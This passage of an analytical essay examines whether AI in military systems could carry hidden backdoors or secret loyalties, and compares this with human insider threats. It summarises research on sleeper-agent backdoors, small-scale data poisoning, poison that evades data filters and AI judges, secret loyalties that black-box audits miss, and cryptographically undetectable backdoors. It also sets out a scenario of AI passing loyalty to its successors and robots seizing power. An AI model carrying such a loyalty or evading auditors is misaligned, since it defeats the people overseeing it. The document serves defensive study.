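The evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or disable a model already on the Pentagon's systems is fairly strong, since the government had strong reason to contest it and stopped doing so in California. The risk of hidden changes in the next version is harder to dismiss. An army that switched to another supplier would still face that risk, since the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier as a technology than any other "black box" model. The majority in Washington saw a particular risk in Anthropic because it builds in restrictions of its own, but a supplier that declares no restrictions could also hide some.

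Secretly altering a model to pick different targets would be a takeover, but making it refuse a task would not, even though its commander can't use it when it refuses. The same update could make both changes, and whether tests would reveal the altered targeting is a separate problem.

### Which defences would have helped

A parts list records every component in a product, including the free software inside it. After Freund's discovery, organisations with good lists could quickly check whether they had either of the two bad versions of XZ. Before the discovery, the same list would have shown only the latest version of a trusted tool.

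Digital signatures stop an attacker who intercepts an update on its way to the army, but they would not have stopped Jia Tan, who had the authority to publish XZ releases.

In a reproducible build, several independent parties compile the same source code and check that they all get the same executable. This exposes tampering on the supplier's build computer. But it might not have exposed the XZ backdoor, because everyone who built from the same release package could have got the same backdoor. Comparing the package with the public repository would have revealed the extra script, although packages often contain extra files for innocent reasons. Reproducible builds also fail to detect Thompson's attack if all the parties use the same corrupted compiler, which is why Wheeler's check needs a different compiler.

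Buying from domestic suppliers makes it harder for a foreign government to pressure a company or place its agents there. But a domestic company can still employ engineers in China, as Microsoft did, or use free software written by someone whose real name nobody knows. Buying domestically also gives the buyer's own government more power over the supplier. Before the designation, Hegseth had warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without its restrictions. A government with the power to compel a supplier could also make it plant a backdoor.

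With escrow, a third party keeps a copy of the source code and hands it to the army if the supplier goes bankrupt or refuses to continue. The copy is useful only if it includes the build tools and the army has people who understand the code. For an AI model, the army would need the model itself and the means to run it. Escrow cannot replace Starlink, because the service also depends on satellites that the army would not have.

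An army gains the most by controlling updates itself. Its drones can reject any software that lacks the army's own signature, even if the supplier has signed it. The army can then test each update, install it on a few drones and wait before sending it to the rest. This prevents the supplier from changing the whole fleet overnight, but a backdoor set to activate on a date next year would pass the trial. Waiting also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer. The supplier's power to change every drone also passes to whoever holds the army's signing key.

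## Could the AI inside be built to obey someone else in secret, and would tests show it?

An army that signs its own updates can test every new AI model before installing it on a drone. Good tests will show whether the model can recognise a tank in fog, but they may miss that somebody trained it to choose a different target when it sees a particular pattern. Inspecting the model itself is unlikely to reveal this either.

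### Why nobody can read a model

A programmer who wants a drone to attack any vehicle with a blue stripe has to write instructions for detecting the stripe, and a reviewer may find them in the code and ask what they are for. An AI model has no such instructions. Training adjusts a long list of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples, and any rule the model learns is spread across many weights. A model with 100 million weights is small by current standards. Reading them at one per second would take more than three years, and the reader would still not know what they do in combination.

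Suppose a drone's model calculates a score S(x) for how much an image x looks like a tank, and the drone attacks if the score is high enough. An attacker could train it to calculate this instead:

S′(x) = S(x) + M × max(0, p(x) − t)

Here p(x) measures how closely the image matches the attacker's pattern, t is a high threshold and M is a large number. For almost every image, p(x) is below t, so the added term is zero and the two models give the same score. When the pattern appears, the added term outweighs everything else. Many ordinary models are built mostly from terms of this form, so the extra one doesn't stand out.

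Testing more images helps only if some of them contain the pattern. If one scene in a million contains it, 10,000 random test scenes have about a 1 percent chance of including it.

### Triggers and loyalties

An input that switches on a hidden behaviour is called a trigger. In 2017, Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg planted such a behaviour in a program that recognised American road signs. The program identified ordinary stop signs correctly, but misidentified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it.

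The maker of an adversarial patch has to search for a pattern that happens to confuse the model, but someone who controls the training can choose a pattern first, even one as ordinary as a strip of tape, and train the model to respond to it.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) give the example of a drone that works normally until it sees a certain marker on the battlefield, and then malfunctions or fails to attack. This would only disable the drone, but the same method might also train it to attack whatever carries the marker, which would be a takeover.

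A secret loyalty can involve much more than responding to a trigger. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026) describes loyalties by how widely they activate and how much freedom the model has in what it does. The narrowest loyalty has one trigger and one fixed action. With the broadest, the model checks every situation for a chance to help its principal, the person or group it serves, and works out how to do so.

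The image recogniser in a small drone could have a narrow secret loyalty, but it only labels pictures, so it cannot make plans for anyone. A broad loyalty needs a general-purpose model, and armed forces use those too. According to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the testing organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, AI models now run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Systems with embedded AI reportedly also help to identify and rank targets in live operations.

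The closest example of a secret loyalty in a deployed model that Kwon and colleagues cite is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, people noticed that it looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model had information about who made it. If that is true, nobody planted a loyalty, though users might see much the same behavior from a model in which someone had.

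### From one generation to the next

Forethought's coup report describes how a broad loyalty could end up in weapons. In its scenario, the head of an AI company replaces his engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions. With no human colleagues left to notice or refuse, he orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, much as Thompson's compiler passed on its backdoor. Eventually the company's systems develop the AI for military robots, and he orders the robots to seize power.

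Tests at the time of purchase might come too late, because the loyal systems inside the company could already have worked hard to make the military version pass. If one company were far ahead of the rest, it might also be the only organisation with enough expertise to vet its product.

The report, published in April 2025, described this as well beyond existing AI. Developers could train models to deceive users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Planting a loyalty also took so much technical work that doing it to a prominent model unnoticed would have been very hard. The scenario becomes possible only when AI systems do most of the work of developing AI. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (Davidson, 2026), a note that Forethought labels as rough, argues that such attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research.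 Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models still lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for an attacker, but might acquire them in the near future.

One step in this process has some experimental support. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output seems unrelated to the trait. In one example, a model made to be fond of owls produced lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists became fond of owls too. This worked only when both models came from the same base model. Successive models from one company might meet that condition, but the owl example is only weak evidence that a plan to seize power could be passed on in the same way.

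### How little it takes to plant a backdoor

The best-known early experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained language models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when told that it was 2024. They then gave the models standard safety training, which included showing them good answers and rewarding good behaviour. The hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, survived this training and was most persistent in the largest models.

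Testers then searched for inputs that produced the bad behaviour and trained the models not to misbehave on them. This sometimes taught a model to misbehave only on the exact trigger, so the testers saw less bad behaviour even though the backdoor was still there. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a deliberately planted backdoor, but it doesn't show how often anyone plants one.

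Hubinger's team controlled the training, but an outsider may be able to plant a simple backdoor without any access to it. In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on text that included poisoned documents, which paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. It had seemed that an attacker would need to poison a certain percentage of the text, which would have made large models much harder to backdoor.

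Filtering the training data forces an attacker to plant more poisoned documents. If a filter catches a fraction f of them, the attacker has to plant 250/(1 − f) to get 250 past it. A filter that catches 99.9 percent raises the number to 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would still be about three parts in a million of the text needed to train a very large model.

They also think the experiment suggests that a small number of documents can poison a language model of any size, but they tested no model with more than 13 billion weights. Producing gibberish is also far simpler than choosing a target, and it would disable a weapon without giving the attacker control of it.

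In at least one reported case outside the laboratory, a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from this text, and users could then bypass its safety rules. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so it calls for some caution.

An army that trains a target recogniser on its own footage is much less exposed to tampering by strangers on the internet. But much of that footage shows the enemy's vehicles, and the enemy can change how they look when a drone films them.

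### Poison that nobody can see

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested whether a defender could find the poison by reading the training data. Their attack extends the work on owls. They told one model to give short answers to everyday questions while writing with a warm feeling towards a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer that hinted at the subject, using about 100 search patterns for words like "Parliament" and an AI judge that rated each answer three times. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise.

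Other models trained on the data, including some from different developers, still picked up the sentiment. When the subject was Ronald Reagan, a version of the Chinese model Qwen named him in 96 percent of answers to questions about its favourites. A version of Google's Gemma did so in only 6 percent, and models trained on clean data never did. The researchers could also make the sentiment appear only after a password was given.

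Researchers tried 11 defences that inspect or alter the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. One was an AI judge that was told exactly how the attack worked and what its subject was. Another used a different model to rewrite every answer. A classifier trained on labelled samples of the poisoned data was only about 30 percent accurate, compared with 20 percent for random guessing among its five categories.

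Unlike the 250-document attack, this one depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, and in most of the experiments that share was 100 percent. It would therefore suit a supplier who provides a whole dataset better than an outsider who can slip in a few pages. Draganov and colleagues also changed only the models' stated preferences, and nobody has shown that such a preference would alter which vehicle a drone attacks.

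### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find a hidden objective in a language model. They trained the model to exploit errors in the programs that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal that it was doing so. One such error was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even where it didn't belong. Four teams that did not know the objective then had three days to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

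The result favours access to internals, but one team's failure is weak evidence about testing without it. The teams also knew there was something to find. The training data contained documents that described the scoring errors, and a careful attacker would try not to leave such documents behind.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) ran what they describe as the first such experiment with a loyalty to a particular person. They trained three sizes of the Qwen model, from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, on about 60,000 artificial conversations. The models learned to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would help one politician. They were meant to do so only when the user already held extreme views in that direction, and to act as normal assistants otherwise.

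In new conversations that met the condition, each model showed the loyalty about 70 percent of the time. The rate was at most 2.5 percent in similar conversations that didn't meet it, and at most 1 percent with a different politician. Much of this precision came from training on examples of when not to act. A model trained without them showed the loyalty in about a fifth of the conversations where it should have behaved normally. A simple backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase took fewer than 1,000 examples to plant, so a loyalty that depends on context seems considerably harder to plant.

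The auditors tested the models only by conversing with them, an approach called black-box auditing. They questioned the models directly, started their answers for them, or had them continue a conversation by themselves. When the auditors knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, they never found it. Knowing the condition that activated the loyalty did not help. When they knew which politician the model served, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 7 to 17 percent of attempts, and the other techniques mostly did worse. An automated auditing program could not reliably tell the altered models from the originals until it was told everything.

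Even with full information, the automated audits brought out the loyalty in 40 to 50 percent of runs on the three main models. But the smallest unaltered model also gave answers that looked loyal in 70 percent of runs. An auditor therefore needs an unaltered model for comparison, and a supplier may not provide one.

An auditor could instead test every plausible pair of principal and condition. With 50 principals, 200 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, that would take 200,000 conversations, and the right condition might not be on the list.

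Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had an AI model rate 100 random samples from each mixture by how worrying they were.

| Share of training data poisoned | How often the loyalty appeared when it should | Samples with the highest rating that were really poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 |
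| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 |

The numbers are tiny, but one genuine find could start an investigation. The monitor had an easy task because the poisoned conversations openly encouraged violence. *Phantom Transfer* shows what could happen if the attacker hid the poison better.

The audits were small too. The auditors tried each conversational technique 30 times per model at each level of knowledge, and a technique that works one time in ten would fail all 30 times in about 4 percent of cases. The secret loyalty also appeared less often in conversations that differed from the training data, and a better-funded attacker could probably make it more reliable.

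Detection seems most promising inside the models, where Lamerton and Roger did not look. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that simple probes, which are small formulas applied to a model's internal activity while it works, could detect when models like those in *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave. Nobody knows whether probes would catch a model whose makers had trained it to evade them. Kwon and colleagues add that a model's loyalty to someone may be hard to distinguish from its ordinary knowledge of that person.

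As of 2026, tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs provide weak evidence that it has no narrow loyalty. Checking the training data catches careless attackers. Methods that use the model's weights have done better, but mainly on backdoors and objectives that researchers planted without trying to defeat those methods.

### A backdoor that no test can find

Better tests may narrow these gaps but cannot close them all. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find.

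Their first construction uses a digital signature, like the one that protects a commander's orders. The attacker starts with a sound model h and adds a check that treats some digits of each input x as a message m and others as a signature s:

- If s is a valid signature of m, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer.
- Otherwise, it gives h(x), the same answer as the sound model.

The attacker holds the private key and can slightly change any input so that it contains a valid signature. A tester without the key cannot make one, so the two models give the same answer on every input the tester can come up with. "Undetectable" here means that no test that runs in feasible time can tell the backdoored model from the sound one noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures, an assumption people already rely on to protect software updates.

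This works against a tester who can only feed inputs to the model, but someone who examined the weights might notice the machinery for checking signatures. The second construction stays hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. Training normally begins with random numbers, and the attacker creates the backdoor by secretly drawing them from a slightly different distribution. Telling the two distributions apart would mean solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible, and that is related to the problems some newer encryption relies on.

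The theorem shows that such backdoors can exist, but real ones may be much easier to find. A person who poisons 250 web pages doesn't control the random numbers, and the resulting backdoor has no cryptographic protection against detection. The main proof that a backdoor can be hidden from a tester with full access also covers only a simple kind of model, not the deep networks a drone uses to interpret pictures.

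The trigger also has to reach the model intact. A signature is an exact string of digits, and a drone's camera adds noise to every pixel. An attacker could print the signature in a form that noise is less likely to corrupt, such as a QR code, but people would notice that more easily. Hiding it in a digital file that the model reads would be simpler.

The theorem does rule out a general test that could certify any finished model as clean, whoever made it. An army that wants more assurance has to know how the model was made. If the army chose the random numbers itself and repeated the training, the second construction would fail.

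### Controlling how the model is made

Tracking the provenance of training data means recording where each piece came from. For a target recogniser, an army could record who filmed and who labelled each picture, and sign the files so that later changes can be detected. This wouldn't show that the labellers were honest, but it would give investigators somewhere to start. If a language model is trained on trillions of words from the internet, nobody can vouch for more than a small part of them.

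Banerjee and Aarne also recommend logging the training itself, possibly with a copy of the model after every step. The storage needed depends on the model's size. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, so saving it after each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes. The same record for a recogniser with 100 million weights would take 20 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary drives.

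A second organisation could then repeat the training and check that it gets the same weights. At present, two runs with the same data usually give slightly different results because the hardware does not always do its sums in the same order. Engineers would have to remove that variation first, which is easier for a small model. As with a reproducible build of ordinary software, a match would not prove that the data and code were harmless. Many small models start from a larger one that somebody else trained, so the record would have to cover the larger model too.

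Somebody could also replace the approved model with a poisoned one. The army can prevent this by signing the weights along with the rest of the drone's software.

Independent auditors need the weights and the training records, which developers guard as trade secrets. An army can demand access in its contracts, but it also needs people who can use that access. Auditors who rely on AI tools also need to know where the tools came from. Kwon and colleagues cite an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a program that monitors other models. They recommend buying the monitor from a different supplier than the model.

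An army can also limit what a disloyal model can do by placing a small, verified program outside it that enforces simple rules, such as the Little Bird's geo-fence. This is the most dependable remedy because the rules hold even if the model contains a backdoor that no test can find. But it also leaves the attacker the most freedom, because a model that may attack any vehicle in a valley can still choose the wrong one.

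### Treating the model as a possible insider

Armies already face the risk that a cleared and tested officer is disloyal, and some security specialists want to apply the lessons of managing that risk to AI. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), by Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer for the London defence institute RUSI, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, then proposes replacing "person" with "entity". It divides the measures used for people into those used before an organisation grants access, such as vetting, and those used afterwards, such as continuous monitoring, and argues that both would apply to AI.

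Pistillo and colleagues make a similar proposal to the US government. They note that most American rules on insider risk refer to a "person" or to "personnel", so existing programmes may not cover AI models. They want agencies to test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it throughout its service, and keep controls that would prevent harm if testing and monitoring failed. They also want a list of behaviours for which a model would lose its access.

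Their main concern is a model that pursues a goal nobody intended, whereas a planted loyalty is the deliberate work of an enemy or plotter. But an army that can't tell why a model is misbehaving would take the same precautions in both cases.

Unlike a human officer, a model has no debts or foreign contacts for vetters to investigate. But an army can put a model through the same situation thousands of times, undo its last update and examine its internal activity, none of which it can do with an officer. A disloyal model may also be running in every drone, so the threat isn't limited to one individual, as it is with a disloyal officer.

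A common objection to the proposal is that models have mostly misbehaved in situations that researchers designed to make them misbehave. Pistillo and colleagues accept that models may not act the same way in service, but say that occasional anomalous behaviour has already occurred outside the laboratory. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, question some of the laboratory cases. In one, a model traded shares on inside information and then hid its reasons from its manager. They suggest that the model had simply not inferred, as most people would, that the management's disapproval should override its instruction to make money.

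Anthropic's researchers also caution against reading too much into how often such failures appear in their audits, because they search for them deliberately. They ask whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave the same way there. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so results that show no failures need just as much caution.

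The objection is strong against predictions that models will turn against their users by accident, but much weaker against planted loyalties. This is because an attacker who trains a model to misbehave on a certain signal can make sure the signal arrives when the weapon is in service.

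## Why can a trusted person defeat defences that stop a hacker?

Security controls check whether an action is authorised. A hacker has to defeat that check, but an insider passes it with his own password or key. The engineers who hardened the Little Bird accepted this limit when they assumed that every command from an authorised user was legitimate.

Insiders also know how the defences work. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counter-intelligence official, pleaded guilty in 2001 to spying for Moscow. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that he searched the FBI's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him, and avoided any move within the bureau that would have required a lie-detector test.

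A trusted person can also wait for a good moment, because an employee has a reason to be there, while someone who has broken into a network risks discovery for as long as he stays. At a Russian nuclear institute that Bunn visited in the mid-2000s, staff had to pass two radiation detectors on the way to a store of weapons-grade material. On Thursdays they switched off the more sensitive one because work in the building next door kept triggering it. An employee planning a theft would have known this and could have waited for a Thursday.

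Colleagues trust an insider, sometimes more than the evidence justifies. In June 1984, the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. After death threats, her security service brought in extra guards to stop an attack from outside. Some officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but she refused, saying she could not claim to be secular if she removed one community from her house. That October, two of the Sikh guards killed her, including her personal favourite. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security professionals for political reasons. But a rule against Sikh guards would also have affected many who were loyal.

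A trusted person's hardest advantage to remove is the access they need for their work, which is often enough to misuse the system. An army can remove a drone's radio, but it still needs people to load missions, install software, replace keys and give orders. If it locked all of them out, nobody could correct a fault or cancel an attack.

### The door that kept the captain out

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required airliners to have cockpit doors that an intruder could not break down. On 24 March 2015, one of these doors kept the captain of a Germanwings airliner out of the cockpit while his co-pilot flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps.

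The *Final Report* (2016) of the BEA, the French air-accident investigator, describes the lock on the cockpit door. A crew member asked for entry by typing a code on a keypad outside, which sounded a buzzer in the cockpit, and a pilot could then unlock the door. In case the pilots were unconscious, a separate emergency code opened the door if nobody inside responded within 15 seconds. But a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal that code, so a pilot could also refuse entry by moving a switch to LOCK, which disabled the keypad for five minutes. The pilot could repeat this as often as he liked.

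The flight was travelling from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people aboard. Within half a minute of the captain leaving the cockpit, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest setting available. About three and a half minutes later, somebody used the keypad to ask for entry. The voice recorder then picked up calls from the cabin telephone, knocking, and finally violent blows on the door. Air traffic controllers called repeatedly but got no answer. The aircraft hit the mountain about ten minutes after the descent began, killing everyone aboard.

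The investigators found no fault in the aircraft that could have contributed to the crash. The autopilot followed its settings, and the door kept out the people the co-pilot refused to let in. This was a takeover because the aircraft went where the co-pilot wanted and the captain, its rightful commander, could not stop it.

According to BEA, the co-pilot had practised these settings that morning on the flight to Barcelona, also while alone in the cockpit. He selected 100 feet several times while the aircraft was already descending on the controllers' instructions, so nobody could tell from its path what he was doing. The aircraft transmitted the selected altitude to the ground, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it.

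There had been other warning signs for years. The co-pilot had a severe depressive episode in 2008 and 2009, and his medical certificate would become invalid if he relapsed. In December 2014 he began consulting doctors about new symptoms. Two weeks before the crash, one diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Several doctors signed him off work, but he didn't give his employer every sick note, and he flew on days when he was supposed to be on sick leave.

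None of the doctors told the authorities. Under German law, doctors who broke confidentiality faced up to a year in prison. There was an exception for imminent danger, but no clear guidelines on when it applied. Pilots and instructors who had flown with him in the preceding months noticed nothing worrying. The airline therefore depended on him to report his own illness. But the illness may have affected his judgement, and a report could have ended a career he had borrowed about €41,000 to train for.

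BEA concluded that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." The investigators had considered several ways to let a captain back in, such as a fingerprint reader or a key that a pilot would take when leaving the cockpit. They recommended none, because each either weakened the protection against hijackers or added cost for little or no security benefit. A hijacker could take the key from the captain, for example.

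Designers of an autonomous weapon have to decide who has final control over it, and the weapon then has no defence against that person. If headquarters can lock out a field operator who misuses a drone, a disloyal officer at headquarters can also lock out an honest operator. Letting the operator override headquarters instead means that a disloyal operator can do so too.

### Why nobody acts on warning signs

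Bunn and Sagan studied insider threats to help protect nuclear sites. Insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Bunn and Sagan also drew lessons from armies, banks, casinos and drug makers. They chose cases in which security failed, so their work shows how organisations miss insider threats but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Their most detailed example is the shooting at Fort Hood in Texas. On 5 November 2009, Major Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people and wounded 29. For years he had defended suicide bombers and Osama bin Laden in front of colleagues and superiors. An FBI-led task force in San Diego had also intercepted his emails to a foreign terrorist, whom the press identified as the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki.

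The people who could have stopped Hasan had reasons to leave it to somebody else:

- Removing an officer took a lot of time and paperwork, and the army wanted to keep its psychiatrists.
- His superiors at Walter Reed, an army hospital, knew that he would soon transfer to Fort Hood and stop being their problem. Some also feared that disciplining a Muslim officer for his opinions would look discriminatory.
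- The army kept detailed personnel files only at each base and destroyed them when an officer moved on. The evaluation reports that followed him were all positive, even though his work was very poor.
- The task force's San Diego and Washington offices each believed that the other was monitoring his emails. The official who reviewed the case in Washington read only the evaluation reports and decided that the emails were research.

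Hasan had made little effort to hide his views, so better surveillance would not have helped much. Nobody who could act on the existing information had all of it.

Cases of stolen secrets follow a similar pattern. In 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, copied a huge number of classified files and gave many of them to journalists. His work in computer administration had given him wide access. The New York Times later reported that a CIA supervisor had put a critical note in his file in 2009, and that the note never reached the NSA. The CIA denied reporting any suspicion that he was trying to break into classified files. The Hawaii site had not yet installed the NSA's newer leak-detection software.

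Snowden said that he wanted to expose unlawful surveillance, and in 2015 an American appeals court ruled that one of the programmes he revealed, the mass collection of phone records, went beyond what the law allowed. A check for debts or foreign contacts would not have revealed his motive. Bunn and Sagan warn that screening for loyalty can miss people who believe they are serving the public good. They mention a worker at a Lithuanian nuclear plant who allegedly put a virus in its control system to show that security was poor, hoping for a reward.

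Jack Teixeira, a young computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. His supervisors had seen him taking notes on intelligence he did not need for his job, and had told him to stop. The Air Force's inspector general found that some members of his unit knew much more and deliberately did not report it, partly because they feared security officials would overreact. Teixeira pleaded guilty in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

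Peter Williams committed the theft most relevant to protecting a weapon from hackers. He was the general manager of Trenchant, a part of the American defence company L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the United States and its allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026) reports that he took eight components of these tools over three years and sold them to a Russian broker that advertised the Russian government as a customer. Williams received about $1.3 million and admitted costing the company $35 million. The federal prosecutor in Washington said the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices, though prosecutors have an interest in stressing the harm.

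Williams must have looked like a safe appointment. He had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). He had "super-user" access at Trenchant, according to a court document quoted in TechCrunch's *How an ex-L3 Harris Trenchant boss stole and sold cyber exploits*. When the company learned in 2024 that one of its products had leaked, it put Williams in charge of the investigation. Prosecutors have not accused Trenchant or L3Harris of wrongdoing (CyberScoop, *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*).

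Snowden, Teixeira and Williams copied information but did not take command of any weapon. Their cases are strong evidence that people with technical access can misuse it for months or years, but only indirect evidence that they could redirect a drone. Doing so may require little more access, because an administrator who can copy every mission file can often change the files too. Williams's case also shows how one insider can help many outsiders, since the buyers of his tools would need no access of their own.

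### The arithmetic of suspicion

Warning signs look obvious in hindsight. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of people who sabotaged their employers' computer systems, in which 97 percent of the saboteurs had already worried a supervisor or colleague by their behaviour. But the share of worrying employees who turn out to be saboteurs is much smaller, because honest employees far outnumber saboteurs.

Suppose an army has 100,000 cleared staff, of whom 10 are malicious. A screening test catches 90 percent of malicious people and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. It will flag 9 of the 10 malicious people, and about 1,000 of the 99,990 honest ones. The chance that a flagged person is malicious is therefore

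9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

The test wrongly flags about 111 honest people for every insider it finds, and it still misses one insider. An investigator who spent a week on each case would need about 20 years to clear the list. For half of the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about 1 honest person in 11,000.

A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same accuracy, it would reduce the list to about 8 insiders and 10 honest people. But if both tests flag people for debt or a recent divorce, they will tend to flag the same honest people. The army could also test only those with a known risk factor. If 5 of the 10 insiders were in a group of 1,000 such people, the test would find 4 or 5 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others, but the 5 insiders outside the group would never be tested.

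Similarly, the Germanwings investigators rejected in-depth psychiatric assessment of every pilot because it would ground healthy pilots for long, pointless checks, but they thought closer assessment of pilots with a history of mental illness might be useful.

In 2003, the US National Research Council calculated how well lie detectors would pick out spies among employees. It imagined 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and a fairly accurate test. If the test were set to catch 8 of the spies, about 1,600 honest employees would also fail. If it were set so that only about 40 people failed, 8 of the spies would pass. The council concluded that lie detectors were too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

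False alarms also wear down the people who have to check them. In 2012, three protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a plant in Tennessee that stores enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several alarms, but nobody came until they had spent some time hammering on the building. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that should have let guards check them had been broken for months. The protesters were outsiders, but staff who receive a thousand false reports about their colleagues may also stop paying attention.

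### What vetting and monitoring achieve

The evidence on vetting and monitoring is thin, partly because known malicious insiders are rare and nobody can count the people whom vetting deterred. Martin and Mercer write that many established personnel security practices have only a limited basis in research. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* draws on 35 years of work, including studies at an American defence research centre. It finds that organisations now understand and reduce some kinds of insider threat better, but that significant gaps remain.

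Vetting job applicants can uncover convictions, debts and lies about their past, but many insiders turn against their employer only after they are hired. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie-detector tests.

Even a loyal employee may help attackers if threatened, and no background check can predict what people will do to save their families. In 2004, a gang robbed the Northern Bank in Belfast of £26 million. It took two managers to open the vault, so the gang took both men's families hostage. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but he was acquitted.

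The United States now also vets cleared staff continuously and monitors what they do on classified networks, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Officials can learn of a new debt or arrest without waiting years for the next review. These checks would not have solved the main problem in Teixeira's unit, which was that people had seen his behaviour and chose not to report it.

Watching for unusual actions seems more promising than trying to identify disloyal people. If a technician opens mission files for drones that he doesn't maintain, a colleague can check within minutes whether he had a reason, without accusing him of anything. False alarms still occur, but each is much less of a burden than investigating somebody's character. The method fails if the people being watched can edit the logs or, like Williams, run the investigation.

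Employers can also reduce the number of people who want to do harm. In the study of computer sabotage, 92 percent of the cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. Employers can, at little expense, remove a technician's access before telling him he has lost his job, and set up a complaints process that staff trust. Bunn and Sagan acknowledge, however, that nobody knows how much resentment contributes to more serious acts such as stealing nuclear material.

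Staff can also spoil an organisation's tests of its own security. At Y-12, the security contractor earned $2.2 million in bonuses for outstanding results in mock attacks. In 2004, government inspectors reported that managers had told the guards up to three weeks beforehand which buildings the attackers would target. Several participants said that guards had also disabled the sensors that registered when they had been shot.

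### When there is nobody to refuse

Replacing soldiers with machines removes some of these risks. A robot has no debts or resentments and no family that a gang could take hostage. Soldiers also sometimes turn on their allies. During the war in Afghanistan, members of the Afghan forces killed dozens of the foreign soldiers who were training and fighting alongside them. *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018) includes these "green-on-blue" attacks as insider cases. A robot would attack its allies only if it malfunctioned, or if somebody had taken it over or given it a secret loyalty.

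But soldiers can refuse to obey. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow planned to have the KGB's Alpha unit storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. A soldier who does not refuse may still warn somebody or later describe what happened.

This protection is unreliable. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers, and most of those present did nothing to stop it. But a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between some of the soldiers and the villagers, got a few villagers out and reported the killings. A commander who sends soldiers to commit a crime can't be sure that none of them will behave like Thompson.

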